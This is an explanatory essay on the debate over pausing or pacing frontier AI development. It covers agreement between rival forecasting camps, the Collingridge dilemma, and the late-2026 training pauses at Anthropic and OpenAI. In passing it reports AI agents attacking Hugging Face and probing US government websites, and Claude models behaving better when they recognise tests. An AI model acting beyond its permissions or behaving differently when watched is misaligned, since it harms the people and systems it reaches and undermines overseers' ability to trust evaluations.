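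People who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on modest measures. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in late 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually. Several of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop that July, and were surprised to find none. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, that nobody should rely on it as the only defense, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both thought that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence.

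These measures are useful across a wide range of risk estimates and cost far less than stopping development. The statement does not call for a pause. The two sides also disagree about what protection advanced AI will need. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage AI's effects, whereas the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already rejected the claims that control without alignment is enough and that society can give "speculative" risks a lower priority.

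Agreement among opponents does not guarantee accuracy either. The group expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI's mathematical proofs in autumn 2026 have already made that look wrong.

Other attempts to find common ground start from goals instead of forecasts. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability among rival powers to make that possible. Both camps could accept these goals without revising their estimates of the risk, but they would still need those estimates to decide how much delay the goals justify.

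### The cases for and against waiting

Amodei wants a slowdown partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet, and he wants safety research to catch up before then. He also argues that more time would let the public deliberate about how to use the technology. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, asks only for tools that would give the world the *option* to delay. Someone can support that without yet thinking a delay is necessary.

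Some concerned people think a year or two would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international deal. If that fails, it wants the US to resume as slowly as it can without losing to China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. Skeptics who doubt that AI development is near any such danger will not accept the comparison.

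The main difficulty with timing is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book on the control of technology. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with little worth studying fits the first half of the dilemma. Opponents of delay can make the same point today, that holding back stronger models also holds back knowledge about them. Supporters can answer with the second half, because waiting for stronger evidence might mean waiting until AI is too hard to change. The dilemma favors neither camp overall, but it supports slowing down when researchers can learn a lot from existing systems and people can still change course.

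Rivals who keep developing AI are a more immediate obstacle to a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI's dangers, then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The year or two he hopes for would usually exceed that lead, so it would require either China's cooperation or a willingness to fall behind.

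A delay by one company would not postpone evidence on the hardest points of disagreement for long, because its competitors would build the more capable systems anyway. The evidence would then come from the company least willing to wait, which might not share it.

Delay could also harden positions. If a pause passes without incident, skeptics can say it was unnecessary and concerned people can say it worked. Both expected this outcome, so it gives neither side a reason to change its mind, but by then they may have spent months defending or attacking a costly policy. There is little direct evidence on whether positions would harden. The 2023 participants didn't become more extreme during eight weeks of debate, but they were anonymous and no policy depended on the result.

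### The pauses of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons for the delay, which were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary and had also paused model launches.

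Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two analyses estimate how much delay these waiting periods would cause if companies kept to them throughout a period of rapid AI progress. The figures for superintelligence are from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the rest are from Lifland.

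| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. Similarly, a waiting period has limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

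A delay of two or three days would not meaningfully postpone any crux. That figure also understates what Anthropic could learn, because the company still gains six weeks to study its existing models before training the next one. The 14-day wait may be more useful for settling disagreements than its length suggests. It restricts only capabilities research, so safety researchers could use those two weeks to test a more capable system before it speeds up the development of its successor.

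OpenAI's pause came earlier, in September, after its agents acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon reports that it was the company's second halt in three months, and that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had "additional safeguards". In November, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply later. Its *People must remain in control of the future* supports building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

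OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's results on a closely related measure and welcomed work on shared measures. But Kaplan warned that the score reflects only what a model learns in pretraining, not what it learns from reinforcement learning. A limit based on it could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Even a perfect measure of capability would not settle the dispute about catastrophe, because the two camps agree much more about capability than about danger.

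Anthropic wanted its pause to improve security and alignment, and OpenAI wanted its pause to allow more safeguards. These are sensible aims, but neither company presented its pause as a way to resolve a stated crux, or said which result would show that the skeptics or the concerned camp had been wrong. OpenAI's first limit comes closest to doing so, because researchers can test how well people monitor existing models, and a clear failure could worry some skeptics. Both camps would need to accept a threshold before the tests began.

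A pause designed to settle part of the dispute could start with a question that needs no new model, such as why newer Claude models behave better in tests, which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute dispute. Researchers could suppress the models' recognition of tests, as they partly did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see how much of the improvement remains. Before the experiment, people from each camp would write down how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk. The Asterisk statement describes a similar plan to develop measures that would show early on whether the world was heading for the future in *AI 2027* or the one in *AI as Normal Technology*. A reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view, and a pause would be a good time to collect it.
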